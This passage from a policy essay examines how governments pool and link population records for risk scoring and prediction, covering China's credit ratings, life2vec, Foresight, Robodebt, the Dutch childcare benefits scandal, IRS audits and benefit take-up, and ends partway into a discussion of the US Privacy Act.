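In March 2026 the State Council issued a plan to rate companies across the country. Backer's *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026) translates the plan, which sets up two kinds of government rating. The NDRC grades a company's overall compliance from A to D, and each industry's regulator then grades the company within that industry. A company with a D from the NDRC can't get an A from its regulator. Offices must update the grades at least once a year and publish the rules behind them.

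These grades are risk scores that regulators use to decide how closely to supervise a firm. Some earlier local versions relied on poor indicators of risk, such as social media comments about a company, which competitors can fake, or the youth of its legal representative. The 2026 plan gives ministries until the end of the year to remove local ratings that ignore national rules. A company that disputes its grade must complain to the department that issued it, and the plan names no outside body to hear an appeal.

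### Why offices keep data back

Chinese offices seldom need matching software like Telangana's, because every citizen has a national identity number and every company a unified code. The obstacle to pooling is that offices don't want to hand over their records.

By November 2020, 667 government units had uploaded 1.26 billion items to City Z's platform. But the courts, the tax office, customs and the central bank answer to their own superiors in the province and in Beijing, so the city could not order them to share data and had to negotiate with the higher office first. The police answered to the city, but they still wouldn't upload the data that the statistics bureau wanted for the census. The commission in charge of social credit had too few staff and no authority over the offices that answered to Beijing. Officials also had little to gain from pushing harder, since they could lose their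 jobs if a reform went wrong. They concentrated on companies, where they could copy earlier inspection systems, and were slowest with the general public.

When the police wanted to share data, they did so quickly. During the pandemic, they uploaded the names of people who had "spread rumours" online. When one of these people applied for something at a government counter, the clerk's screen flagged the record, and the clerk might refuse the application.

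MERICS reported that only 10% to 25% of the records on various industry blacklists reached the central databases. Provinces and cities collected different things in different formats, and some uploaded spreadsheets as images. The 2026 plan forbids officials from using ratings to protect local firms or keep outsiders out of a market, which suggests that some had done so.

Beijing has since tried to make sharing compulsory. A State Council regulation in force since August 2025 divides government data into records that offices must share freely, records they share on conditions, and records they may withhold. An office has ten working days to answer a request for conditional data. As under Estonia's once-only principle, it may not ask the public again for facts it can get from another office. The regulation also bars unexplained refusals, which gives a city like Z a rule to cite, but the office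 holding the records still makes the first decision about their category.

The 2026 rating plan orders departments to copy the relevant company data onto the national platform, but the platform needs the supplying department's consent to pass ratings to other offices. Departments therefore seem to be pooling more records on companies. No comparable figures show whether the same is true for individuals, and the 10% to 25% estimate is at least five years old. Local governments buy more police surveillance platforms after unrest, and MERICS warned that these platforms had advanced much faster and with fewer limits than social credit.

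### Datasets for AI developers

Training AI is the latest reason for pooling records. In June 2026 the National Data Administration, a government agency that sets data policy, ordered the construction of AI datasets in 19 sectors. The sectors include healthcare, public security and social credit, according to Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*. A national platform where suppliers list datasets and developers can search for them had begun a trial run on 29 April.

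China officially aims to make data "physically distributed but logically centralized", so that files stay with their owners while one catalogue covers them all. This layout resembles X-Road in some ways, but AI developers want large sets of records to train models, not an answer about one person. China's standards also judge a dataset partly on whether its content has the "correct" viewpoint. State-supervised data exchanges log each transaction and must by law give data to the police and security services on request.

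Officials counted more than 500 petabytes of high-quality datasets by September 2025, according to USCC's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026). It is not clear how much of this comes from personal files, because the total also includes encyclopaedia text, industrial measurements and much else. The report also describes low-quality data and private firms that hesitate to take part. Hoffman expects the datasets to make social credit and policing more effective over time. Her evidence so far is of plans and infrastructure, and she acknowledges that progress in joining social credit data has been uneven.

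Local governments adopted language models much faster than they had learned to share records. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, free model in January 2025, cities rushed to install it. Within weeks Futian, a district of Shenzhen, announced 70 AI "digital employees" for 240 kinds of task, such as drafting documents and routing residents' complaints. Such a model can read Yang Qiuyun's handwritten forms or a petitioner's thousand letters, but it can't use files that a tax office refuses to release.

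National guidelines from October 2025 say that language models should assist officials, who remain responsible for decisions. They also tell counties and smaller places to use models and computing power provided by higher levels of government instead of building their own. This saves money and probably improves the models, but a county clerk's questions and the records attached to them may then pass through a system that the province runs.

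## What models can predict from linked population records

China's planners want pooled records partly as training data for AI. Danish researchers had already trained a model, life2vec, on the records of millions of Danes. It made headlines in 2023 as an AI that could predict death, and it raised the prospect of governments forecasting individual lives from records that nobody else holds. Later studies, however, found that such models can usefully rank large groups of people but are often wrong about individuals, and that adding millions more records improves them surprisingly little.

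### From register to training data

life2vec is a transformer, a neural network that learns from sequences. Chatbots use the same design to learn from words in order. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, describe how they gave the network events in order instead.

The records of Anna Holm, the invented nurse from Odense, would enter the model as a long string of tokens, the units that a transformer reads. Each time her employer pays her, the software adds a short "sentence" of tokens for her job, industry, municipality and which of 100 income bands she falls into. A hospital visit adds tokens for the diagnosis and the type of admission. Every sentence also includes her age and the date. The string covers 2008 to 2015 and holds at most 2,560 tokens, so the software drops the earliest events if they don't all fit.

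Training had two stages. First, the researchers hid some of the tokens and trained the model to predict them from the rest. They also shuffled some events so that the model had to learn the usual order of life events. The researchers didn't give the model the meanings of the codes, but it arranged the 100 income bands from lowest to highest and put related diagnoses close together. In the second stage, they used records of which people had died to train the model to predict death.

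### What "78% accurate" means

The team kept 3.25 million residents aged 25 to 65 in its data and predicted which of the middle-aged ones would survive the four years from January 2016. On its main measure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, life2vec scored 0.41, about 11% better than the simpler methods the team tried, which included life tables based only on age and sex.

Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reported that the model was more than 78% accurate. Deaths before 65 are so rare that a model predicting survival for everyone would be right far more often than that. The figure makes sense only as balanced accuracy, which averages the model's accuracy for people who died and its accuracy for people who lived. Random guessing scores 50% on that measure. Christina Silcox, a health policy researcher at Duke University, told the magazine that she wouldn't quit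 her job over one of the model's forecasts.

Some deaths are hard to predict from the records. The researchers looked at five people who died although the model had rated them among the most likely to survive. Two had accidents, two had cancer and one had a heart attack.

Savcisens and colleagues also used life2vec to predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire, and it did better than chance. An older type of neural network trained on the same records did too, so they credited much of life2vec's versatility to the data.

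Danish rules forbid the use of life2vec for automated decisions about individuals. Sune Lehmann, one of its creators, told Scientific American that he felt comfortable building it partly because he trusts the Danish government. He would not have felt comfortable building it in the United States, which has no federal data privacy law.

### Forecasting disease

Delphi-2M, a transformer that forecasts more than 1,000 diseases, offers a better test of whether national records give a state an advantage. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues trained it on data from 402,799 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a long-running research study, then tested it on 1.93 million Danes without changing the model (*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, 2025).

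The accuracy score is the chance that the model ranks a person who develops a disease above a similar person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Delphi-2M averaged 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. In the Danish registers it averaged 0.67, against 0.69 in the nearest British equivalent. A model trained on volunteers therefore worked almost as well on a foreign population as on its own, and its developers didn't need a state register to train it.

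Companies hold large medical collections too. According to *TWICE* (2026), a paper on simulating intensive-care patients, a model called CoMET learned from the records of 118 million patients, about twice the population of England. The software company Epic pools these records from 310 health systems. *SurvivEHR*, by Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues, used the records of 23 million patients of British family doctors.

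Delphi-2M also learned patterns that came from record-keeping rather than disease. Hospitals diagnose 93% of septicaemia cases, and the model predicted septicaemia at eight times the usual rate in people who had any other hospital record. Some of those people were sicker. But the Biobank also lacked hospital files for some participants, so their septicaemia could not appear in the data, and the model learned that pattern too. For diabetes, one standard blood test predicted better than the model.

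Shmatko and colleagues suggest adding up forecasts for individuals to plan a region's hospitals and screening. This seems the safest use, because planners need an accurate total, and many errors about individuals cancel out in the total.

### Foresight and the family doctors

England's National Health Service (NHS) tried to train a model on the records of nearly everyone in the country. In May 2025, King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) announced the model, Foresight, which researchers there and at University College London were training on data from 57 million people. NHS England had removed names and other personal details and kept the data in its own secure computing environment. The researchers started from Llama 2, Meta's openly released language model. Richard Dobson, who co-led the project, called the data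 "broad but shallow" and hoped to add doctors' notes, blood tests and scans later.

Some of the records came from family doctors (GPs), who had released them for Covid-19 research. Each GP practice is legally responsible for its own patients' records (Ali 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said that nobody had told it about the AI project. The committee wanted the project paused and wanted NHS England to refer itself to the data protection regulator (RCGP 2025). NHS England then paused the project, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, about four weeks after Foresight became public.

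The project's supporters could point to the secure environment and the removal of identities. Experts cited in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) warned that health records without names can still contain enough detail to identify people. medConfidential (2025), a group that campaigns for patient confidentiality, complained to the regulator that a pandemic project was serving as cover for work that began only in 2023, which, if true, was a clear case of function creep.

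NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* still described the project as paused in July 2026. Two cabinet ministers had already praised the model, but no one has published evidence of how well it predicts, so the public can't judge what has been lost by pausing it. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says the team's recent paper contains no results because the team had not asked for any to be cleared for release before work stopped.

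Doctors could halt Foresight because the law gave them control of part of the data. Ali worries about a proposal to move control of patients' records from clinicians to politicians, which would weaken that check.

### Predicting births

Doubts about forecasting lives predate life2vec. In the Fragile Families Challenge, published in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how children in an American study and their families would fare. Their predictions were mostly inaccurate, even though they had detailed data collected over more than 15 years. Savcisens and colleagues argued that the much finer detail in Danish registers made more accurate predictions possible. A Dutch contest has since tested a similar idea on a different outcome.

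*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used survey answers, and others used registers covering all 5.9 million people in that age group, including their taxes, jobs, homes and relatives. The organisers scored each entry with F1, which combines the share of actual births that a model predicts with the share of its predicted births that happen, and has a maximum of 1.

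The best register model used decision trees, an established statistical method, and scored 0.59. It identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. A version of life2vec and a language model given each person's life as prose both scored 0.57.

The best survey model scored 0.76 after training on only 987 people with known outcomes. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raised its score relative to the register model's, and adjusting for this cut the score to between 0.63 and 0.68. But when the organisers ran both models on the same people, the register model still made larger errors. The survey's main advantage was that it asked whether people planned to have children, and registers don't record people's intentions. A model that used only the answer to that question scored 0.64.

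Training the register model on more than 100,000 people barely improved its predictions. This weakens the claim that exclusive records give governments exceptional foresight, because a company or university could train a similar model on a sample of willing participants. The government's advantage is that it can apply the model to all 5.9 million people without asking any of them.

Some of the error comes from chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated chance in conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure, and estimated that even a model with perfect knowledge of people's plans could not score above roughly 0.88 to 0.96 on the register population. The score of 0.59 is far below that ceiling, so missing information probably matters a lot too. The organisers withheld prescriptions and medical treatments as too sensitive. A government with fewer scruples could include them, which might improve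 the score, though Sivak and colleagues expect limited gains.

### Better predictions or more caseworkers

A weak forecast can still be useful if it helps an office decide whom to see first. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, tested this on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained a decision-tree model to predict how long each person would be out of work. The model explained 15% of the variation, which is typical for predictions about people's lives.

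In these data, about 15% of spells without work lasted longer than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Suppose 1,000 people register at a job centre and about 150 of them will become long-term unemployed. If staff can interview 250 people and follow the model's ranking, they will meet about 84 of the 150, compared with 38 if they choose at random. About two-thirds of their interviews will go to people who would have found work within a year anyway. To reach three-quarters of the 150, staff would have to interview about 400 people.

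The office could spend its next euro on interviewing more people or on a better model. The researchers compare the two with a ratio:

prediction-access ratio = gain from screening more people ÷ gain from predicting better

A ratio of 2 means that screening an extra 10% of people finds twice as many of those at risk as raising the share of variation the model explains by 10 percentage points. Hiring interviewers is then the better choice as long as it costs less than twice as much as improving the model. The ratio was above 1 in the conditions most real systems operate in. Better prediction was worth more when an office had no useful model or when its model was already nearly perfect.

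A four-level decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer of the people at risk than the full model. Caseworkers can read such a tree and explain it to their clients, which makes decisions easier to challenge.

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) uses a larger German dataset of more than 60 million employment entries. It supports the same conclusion as the Dutch contest, that employment agencies improve their predictions mainly by learning more about each jobseeker, not by collecting data on more jobseekers. Researchers built the dataset by linking several official sources, and the agency's staff don't yet use it in their daily work.

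### One million claimants

The German calculation assigns no harm to a wrong flag, which is reasonable when the flag leads to an unnecessary interview but not when it leads to a demand for repayment.

Suppose an office pays benefits to one million people, and 1% of the payments are wrong. A model catches 80% of the wrong payments and flags 5% of the correct ones by mistake.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
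|---|---|---|---|
| Payment is wrong | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Payment is correct | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 57,500 | 942,500 | 1,000,000 |

The model flags 57,500 people and is right about 8,000 of them, or 14%. The other 49,500 are false positives, even though the model's balanced accuracy is 87.5%, well above life2vec's. Correct payments outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags.

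Catching more of the wrong payments would hardly improve the accuracy of the model's flags. Even if it found all 10,000, only 17% of its flags would be right. If it caught as many as it does now but flagged 0.5% of correct payments instead of 5%, that share would be 62%. The same model would also do much better in a group where errors are common. If 10% of payments were wrong, 64% of its flags would be right.

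A flag from such a model is a reason to check a person's file. Officials who treat it as proof will mostly punish innocent people, a mistake behind some of the best-known benefit fraud scandals. The calculation also assumes that each record is linked to the right person, which software that matches files by name can't guarantee.

### What language models and agents change

The Dutch result suggests that language models have not made forecasts much better, but they have made records easier to use. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) describes turning Swedish register entries into written life stories so that existing language software could predict who would move house. *LifeSentence* (2026) presents a language model tuned on life histories from long-running surveys. Researchers can give it typed requests such as "generate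 all events until retirement" instead of writing code.

Language models can also learn from written case files. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), researchers gave an open language model hospital patients' earlier notes and used the later notes to check its predictions. The trained model slightly outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5. The experiment used archived records and did not affect any patient's care. A benefits office with decades of caseworkers' notes could use the same method, because the later notes in each file show whether a prediction from the earlier ones was right. Few organisations outside government have files like these on so many poor people.

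Officials could also search databases in plain language. A language model translates the question into a database query, and the database runs it as an ordinary lookup. The translation may not match what the official meant. If an official asks which pensioners in Odense have never claimed help with heating, the query has to either include or leave out people whose claims the office refused. The official gets an exact list either way and may not notice whether it includes them. Plain-language access also lets far more staff search the records, which makes logs like Estonia's more important.

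With AI agents, a government is no longer limited by its clerks' time. If a clerk needs an hour to check each of the 57,500 flagged files, the work would occupy about 35 people for a year. An agent could skip the checks and send accusations to everyone on the list in an afternoon, including 49,500 people whose payments were correct.

The office could instead have the agent check each file before anyone sends a letter. If the agent confirmed 80% of the real errors and 5% of the false flags, 8,875 cases would remain, and 72% of them would be real errors. But this works only if the agent has information that the first model lacked. If both rely on the same mistaken wage record, the second check will repeat the error.

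AI agents may therefore add more to a state's capacity than to its ability to predict. Extra capacity mattered most in the German study, although nobody has shown that an agent's reading of a file is as useful as an interview with a caseworker.

Documented deployments, such as Futian's "digital employees", are still modest. NHS England has been working on AI-assisted discharge summaries, the notes that hospitals write when patients go home. NHS England (2026) recorded in January that the project's data protection assessment was still not complete, because of its complexity and Christmas staff shortages. Governments have published little about agents that search or act on population records, so it is hard to say how common they are.

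### What the records leave out

Some gaps would remain even with perfect software. A cleaner whose customers pay her in cash may have the same tax record as someone with no work. Inspectors discover some undeclared work, but their results, like those of the IRS's audits, cover only the cases they chose to check.

Undocumented residents may not appear in a population register, so no model can rank them for help or any other purpose. Data cleaning can also remove people with irregular lives. Savcisens and colleagues kept only residents with at least 12 income records in 2015, which gave the model fuller histories to learn from but removed people with few payments. A government can try to fill such gaps by linking records from schools and clinics, but people who fear the authorities may then avoid those services, which harms families and makes the records less complete.

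Records also don't show causes. In life2vec, a high income or a managerial job pushed the forecast towards survival and a psychiatric diagnosis pushed it towards death, but this doesn't mean that a promotion would lengthen anyone's life. Shmatko and colleagues similarly warn that doctors should not treat Delphi-2M's patterns as causes they could change.

The German model estimates who will be out of work for a long time, but not whom a training course would help. Some of those at greatest risk might gain a great deal from the course, and others nothing. To find out who benefits, the agency would have to offer places to some people and not to others, preferably by lottery, as Andhra Pradesh did with its smartcards. It could then use its linked records to see who found work, without a survey.

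## Whom the systems serve: catching wrong claims or finding unmet need

Linked records can show that a state has paid somebody too much, too little or nothing. If a tenant's wages rise and nobody reduces her rent support, her wage and benefit records will not match. They will also not match if her wages fall and nobody raises her support. Software can search for either mismatch, but officials decide which one it looks for, and they have usually chosen overpayment.

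### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of daycare for parents who work or study, from a third for high earners to 96% for some of the poorest. It pays in advance and settles up after the year ends, so some parents have to pay money back. In 2013 the tax office, which ran the scheme, began scoring claims with a statistical model. According to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), the office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect claims. The model compared each new claim with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and daycare, and gave it a risk score between 0 and 1. Staff checked the 100 highest-scoring claims each month by hand, but they couldn't see why the model had picked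 them.

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The scorecard for May 2018 put Dutch and non-Dutch applicants nine points apart. Being foreign raised the estimated risk, though the head of the benefits office said it could never produce a high score alone. Foreigners can claim if they live in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The regulator found the use of nationality unnecessary and discriminatory. The office had already dropped the indicator in October 2018, because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict wrong claims.

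Staff also used nationality in plain database searches. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

Much of the model's harm came from how officials used its scores. The head of the benefits office told the regulator that the model was meant to catch errors early, so that parents wouldn't face large repayments later. Officials could have responded to a high score with a helpful phone call. Instead, Amnesty International found, they suspended payments and demanded more evidence, often without telling parents what was missing. A missing signature on a daycare contract was enough for the office to reclaim everything it had paid. Poorer parents owed the most because they had received the most. When someone labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the office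 assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let them pay in instalments.

Amnesty cautioned that the algorithm was only one part of the scandal. The model mainly influenced which families were picked out, and strict rules and refusals to listen would have ruined families even if clerks had picked the files by hand.

Denmark's benefits agency has also used nationality in a model for finding people who moved abroad but kept collecting benefits. Amnesty reported that 90% of the cases opened using the model turned out not to be fraud, according to Fortune (2024). That rate is unsurprising when wrong claims are rare, as the calculation for one million claimants showed.

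### Compensating the parents

The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, having promised wronged parents at least €30,000 each. By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 victims, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to parliament. After a full assessment, victims received about €40,400 on average. The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, of which just over €1.7 billion was compensation from the two main schemes. The budget is now approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

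Compensation has been slow. Judges set the compensation agency 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it missed 14,083 of them. By June 2026 more than 20,000 parents had applied for additional damages. A foundation that handles some of these claims was settling about 300 a month in September and needed to reach 675 to finish by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The government will probably miss that deadline, and each extra year would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). The total cost may also grow. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti in *Een uitspraak van de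 Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

Some of the compensation may have gone to parents whom the tax office never wronged. The newspaper NRC, drawing on seven sources and internal memos, reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The government had recognised them as victims because the tax office seemed to have stopped their benefits without first sending a letter. Records of such letters existed, but ministers kept them from the staff who assessed the claims. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the minister responsible, Sandra Palmen, called the report wrong and incomplete. She wrote that the records show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent replied. She refused to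 reopen the cases.

The true number is therefore unknown. A missing document counted against the parent during the fraud hunt but against the state during the repair. Both policies led to errors, and those under the second favoured claimants.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency matched benefit claims against tax records to find people who seemed to have earned more than they declared. The scheme, which the public called Robodebt, used no statistical model.

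The tax office held yearly totals, but the law based benefits on income in each fortnight. To estimate fortnightly income, software divided a person's yearly earnings evenly across the year. Suppose a shop assistant earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on unemployment benefit. She truthfully declares no income while on benefit.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
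|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income she declared | No claim | A$0 |
| Income the averaging assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she failed to report A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefit. Under the 2016 income test, A$1,000 would have cut a single adult's payment by about A$520, nearly all of it. Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to a debt of almost A$6,800, though she owed nothing. The method is accurate only for people with steady earnings all year, who seldom need unemployment benefit.

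Staff had always known that a mismatch could be innocent. Before automation they investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, often by asking employers for pay records. The new system sent out up to 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to find payslips that could be several years old. If recipients didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the software generally used the average.

Government lawyers advised in 2014 that the law didn't allow debts based on averaging. The government conceded this in court in November 2019 and later stopped the scheme. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The settlement he approved refunded that money, cancelled the remaining debts and added A$112 million in compensation. Two mothers told a royal commission, a type of public inquiry,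 that their sons had killed themselves after learning of their debts. The commission's 2023 report called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Lawyers then used the commission's evidence to reopen the class action, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

The same match could also have shown who had been underpaid. Casual workers who overestimated their earnings to be safe would have shown up as clearly as those who underestimated them.

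### What the IRS told its software to find

The strongest evidence that the choice of target matters comes from American tax audits. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year. The IRS doesn't ask taxpayers their race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

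Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit for low-paid workers. Black taxpayers made about 21% of these claims but faced about 43% of the audits of claimants. Nobody had programmed the software to consider race. It prioritized credits that people seemed to have claimed wrongly, for instance for a child who lived mostly with another relative. The IRS can check such claims cheaply by post.

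A claimant can also underpay tax by hiding income from a small business. This costs the treasury as much per dollar as wrongly paid credit, but audits of business income take longer and need more skilled staff.

The IRS audits some returns at random for research, so the team could simulate what other ways of choosing would have found. They compared several targets:

- **Total unpaid tax.** When the model looked for the largest sums, the IRS would not have audited Black claimants at a higher rate than others.
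- **Wrongly claimed credits.** When the model looked only for these, the gap returned.
- **Fewest wasted audits.** When the model avoided audits that would end with no change, it also tended to select more Black taxpayers. This target rewards finding many small, certain errors over a few large ones.

Fairer audits would therefore also have raised more revenue, and the reliance on cheaper audits prevented both. These results come from a simulation, and a real programme aimed at business income would need more trained auditors. In May 2023 the IRS's commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told senators that the agency's early research supported the findings. That September the IRS said it would substantially cut postal audits focused on certain credits.

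### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Better design may not fix a fraud model, as Amsterdam learned. The city spent about half a million euros trying to build a fair model to help caseworkers decide which welfare applications to investigate. Dutch judges had stopped another fraud-scoring system, SyRI, in 2020, and officials knew what had happened to parents in the childcare benefits scandal. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

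Smart Check was a type of statistical model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender, age and postcode. The developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. In tests, it still wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people, because seemingly neutral characteristics can differ between groups. The team then reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others, and the gap narrowed.

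In spring 2023 the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications over three months. The bias came back in a different direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers did, without finding more real problems. The city ended the project that November.

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compare Smart Check with five other systems, including a police platform in China, to find design features that make authoritarian practices easier, such as encoding protected traits and human oversight that exists only on paper. They stress that the six systems are comparable in how people built and ran them, not in scale or impact. Amsterdam at least compared its model with its own staff and accepted the result, which neither the Dutch tax office nor the Australian government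 did in time.

Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients, opposed Smart Check from the start. Its members objected to treating applicants as suspects, even if suspicion was spread evenly across groups. The pilot could test whether the model was fair and accurate, but not whether looking for fraud was the best use of the money.

### People who never claimed

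In Britain, official estimates suggest that about a third of the pensioner households entitled to Pension Credit, a top-up for the poorest, don't receive it. About a fifth of eligible Americans miss out on the earned income tax credit. Some don't know about these benefits, and others find the forms too hard or the sums too small.

Governments' records can be used to find some of the people who are missing out on benefits. For *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) worked with a non-profit in Pennsylvania that used public health insurance rolls to identify about 30,000 older people who probably qualified for food aid but weren't getting it. These people were randomly divided into groups. After nine months, 6% of those who heard nothing had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received a letter and 18% of those who also got help with the application. But the people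 who enrolled because of the letters or help were, on average, less poor and less sick than those who enrolled unprompted.

Reminders can also fail. Linos and colleagues (2022), in *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?*, tested letters and text messages in California in experiments with a million observations and found no effect on whether people filed a return or claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit.

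Automatic enrolment lets people receive benefits without filling in a form. Adams's OECD review, *Modernising Access to Social Protection*, describes how Norway pays child benefit automatically after a hospital birth and Slovakia pays a childbirth allowance without the family having to do anything. Estonia still asks parents to confirm an offer. Canada changed its law in 2012 so that the pension office could enrol people using age and tax records, and close to half of new pensioners now receive the basic pension without applying. New Zealand automatically adds a winter energy payment for people on certain benefits and pensions.

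These systems use lookups and written rules, which suit benefits that depend on a few reliable facts. Means-tested benefits are harder to automate because an office needs to know who shares a household and what they earned recently. If its records are out of date, an automatic payment can become a debt. Canada still needs forms from people whose records are incomplete, and some of them may be among those most in need.

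### Phone records in Togo

Togo, in West Africa, had no register of poor people when the Covid-19 pandemic began in 2020. Within weeks, its government launched Novissi, a cash programme that people applied for by phone. At first, officials chose recipients by the occupation listed on their voter registration. This was function creep, the use of data beyond its original purpose, but it benefited the recipients.

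To reach poor rural areas later that year, the government worked with the charity GiveDirectly and a group of economists. They surveyed several thousand people by phone about their living conditions, then trained a statistical model to recognise signs of poverty in phone companies' records of calls, texts and mobile data. The model ranked subscribers in the 100 poorest districts, and those it estimated were living on less than US$1.25 a day could receive about US$15 a month for five months.

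Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid*, compared the phone-data model with the government's alternatives. The model wrongly left out 4% to 21% fewer poor people than choosing recipients by place would have done. It made 9% to 35% more of these errors than methods based on a full social register would have made, but no such register existed. It also couldn't identify anyone without a phone.

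Later work has supported part of the approach. In a randomised trial, surveys showed that the payments improved food security and mental health, but researchers could not detect these gains in the phone records. A model that can help choose recipients may therefore be useless for judging whether the money worked. A study of 106,000 households in Bangladesh found that household surveys identified the poor more accurately than phone data, but that phone data was more cost-effective for national programmes because surveying everyone is expensive. Togo has been building a biometric identity system and a social register, which would give its government its own records.

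### Why enforcement tends to come first

Governments have a budgetary incentive to search for overpayments. Money that an office recovers counts as a saving, while finding people who never claimed benefits they are legally entitled to adds to spending. The Dutch tax office had to show that its fraud methods recovered enough to cover their cost. Amnesty International described this requirement as an incentive to seize money whether or not the accusations were accurate. Australia's government counted on savings of more than A$1 billion from Robodebt before the scheme had started.

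The costs of a mistake come years later, and often another government has to pay them. The Dutch compensation budget alone is nearly €12 billion, or about €20,000 for each of the 583,000 households that were receiving childcare benefit when the regulator reported.

Political pressure also pushes governments toward catching wrong claims. In the Netherlands, a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The outcry hardened the tax office's approach. A pensioner who goes without heating rarely makes the news, and may not know there is anything to complain about.

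The available data are also better suited to catching wrong claims than to finding unmet need. Past investigations provide training examples for fraud models, but nobody investigates people who never applied, so an office has to run surveys or trials to learn who they are.

There are good reasons to look for wrong claims too. The Dutch scheme deliberately paid parents before checking their claims, which helped families but also made theft easy. Money stolen by gangs can't be spent on others, such as pensioners, and voters may stop supporting benefits that they think people abuse.

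Governments have put providing benefits ahead of catching wrong claims mainly where a benefit goes to nearly everyone in a group and one or two facts settle who qualifies. A birth record leaves little to investigate, and Adams suggests that child benefits may have come first because newborns are easy to identify in hospital. Governments can also put provision first in emergencies, when speed matters more than precision, as it did in Togo.

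Changing what an office must report could help elsewhere. The official error rate for American food aid adds underpayments to overpayments, so a state can't improve its score by underpaying people. In the 2024 fiscal year the rate was about 10.9%, including 1.7 points from underpayments. But the rate covers only households already receiving the aid, so it leaves out families who never applied.

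## When records are turned to a new purpose: the United States, 2025–2026

American food-aid offices at least check records for the purpose people supplied them for. In 2025 the federal government began using pension and tax records to check voters' citizenship and to find immigrants it wanted to deport. This is function creep. Congress had passed a law to prevent it half a century earlier, so the American case tests how well such a law can work.

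### The Privacy Act and its gaps

Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974, four months after the Watergate scandal forced President Richard Nixon to resign. Agencies were moving their files onto computers, and lawmakers feared that officials would combine those files into one national file. The act forbids agencies to share a person's record without that person's written consent unless one of about a dozen exceptions applies. Agencies must publish a notice describing each set of records they search by name or number. People can see their own records and ask for corrections. The act protects citizens and permanent residents, but not visa holders or people in the country unlawfully.

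The widest exception, called "routine use", lets an agency share records for a use compatible with the purpose it collected them for, if it announces that use first. The agency writes the announcement itself, whereas the German census judges wanted parliament to name the purposes in a statute.

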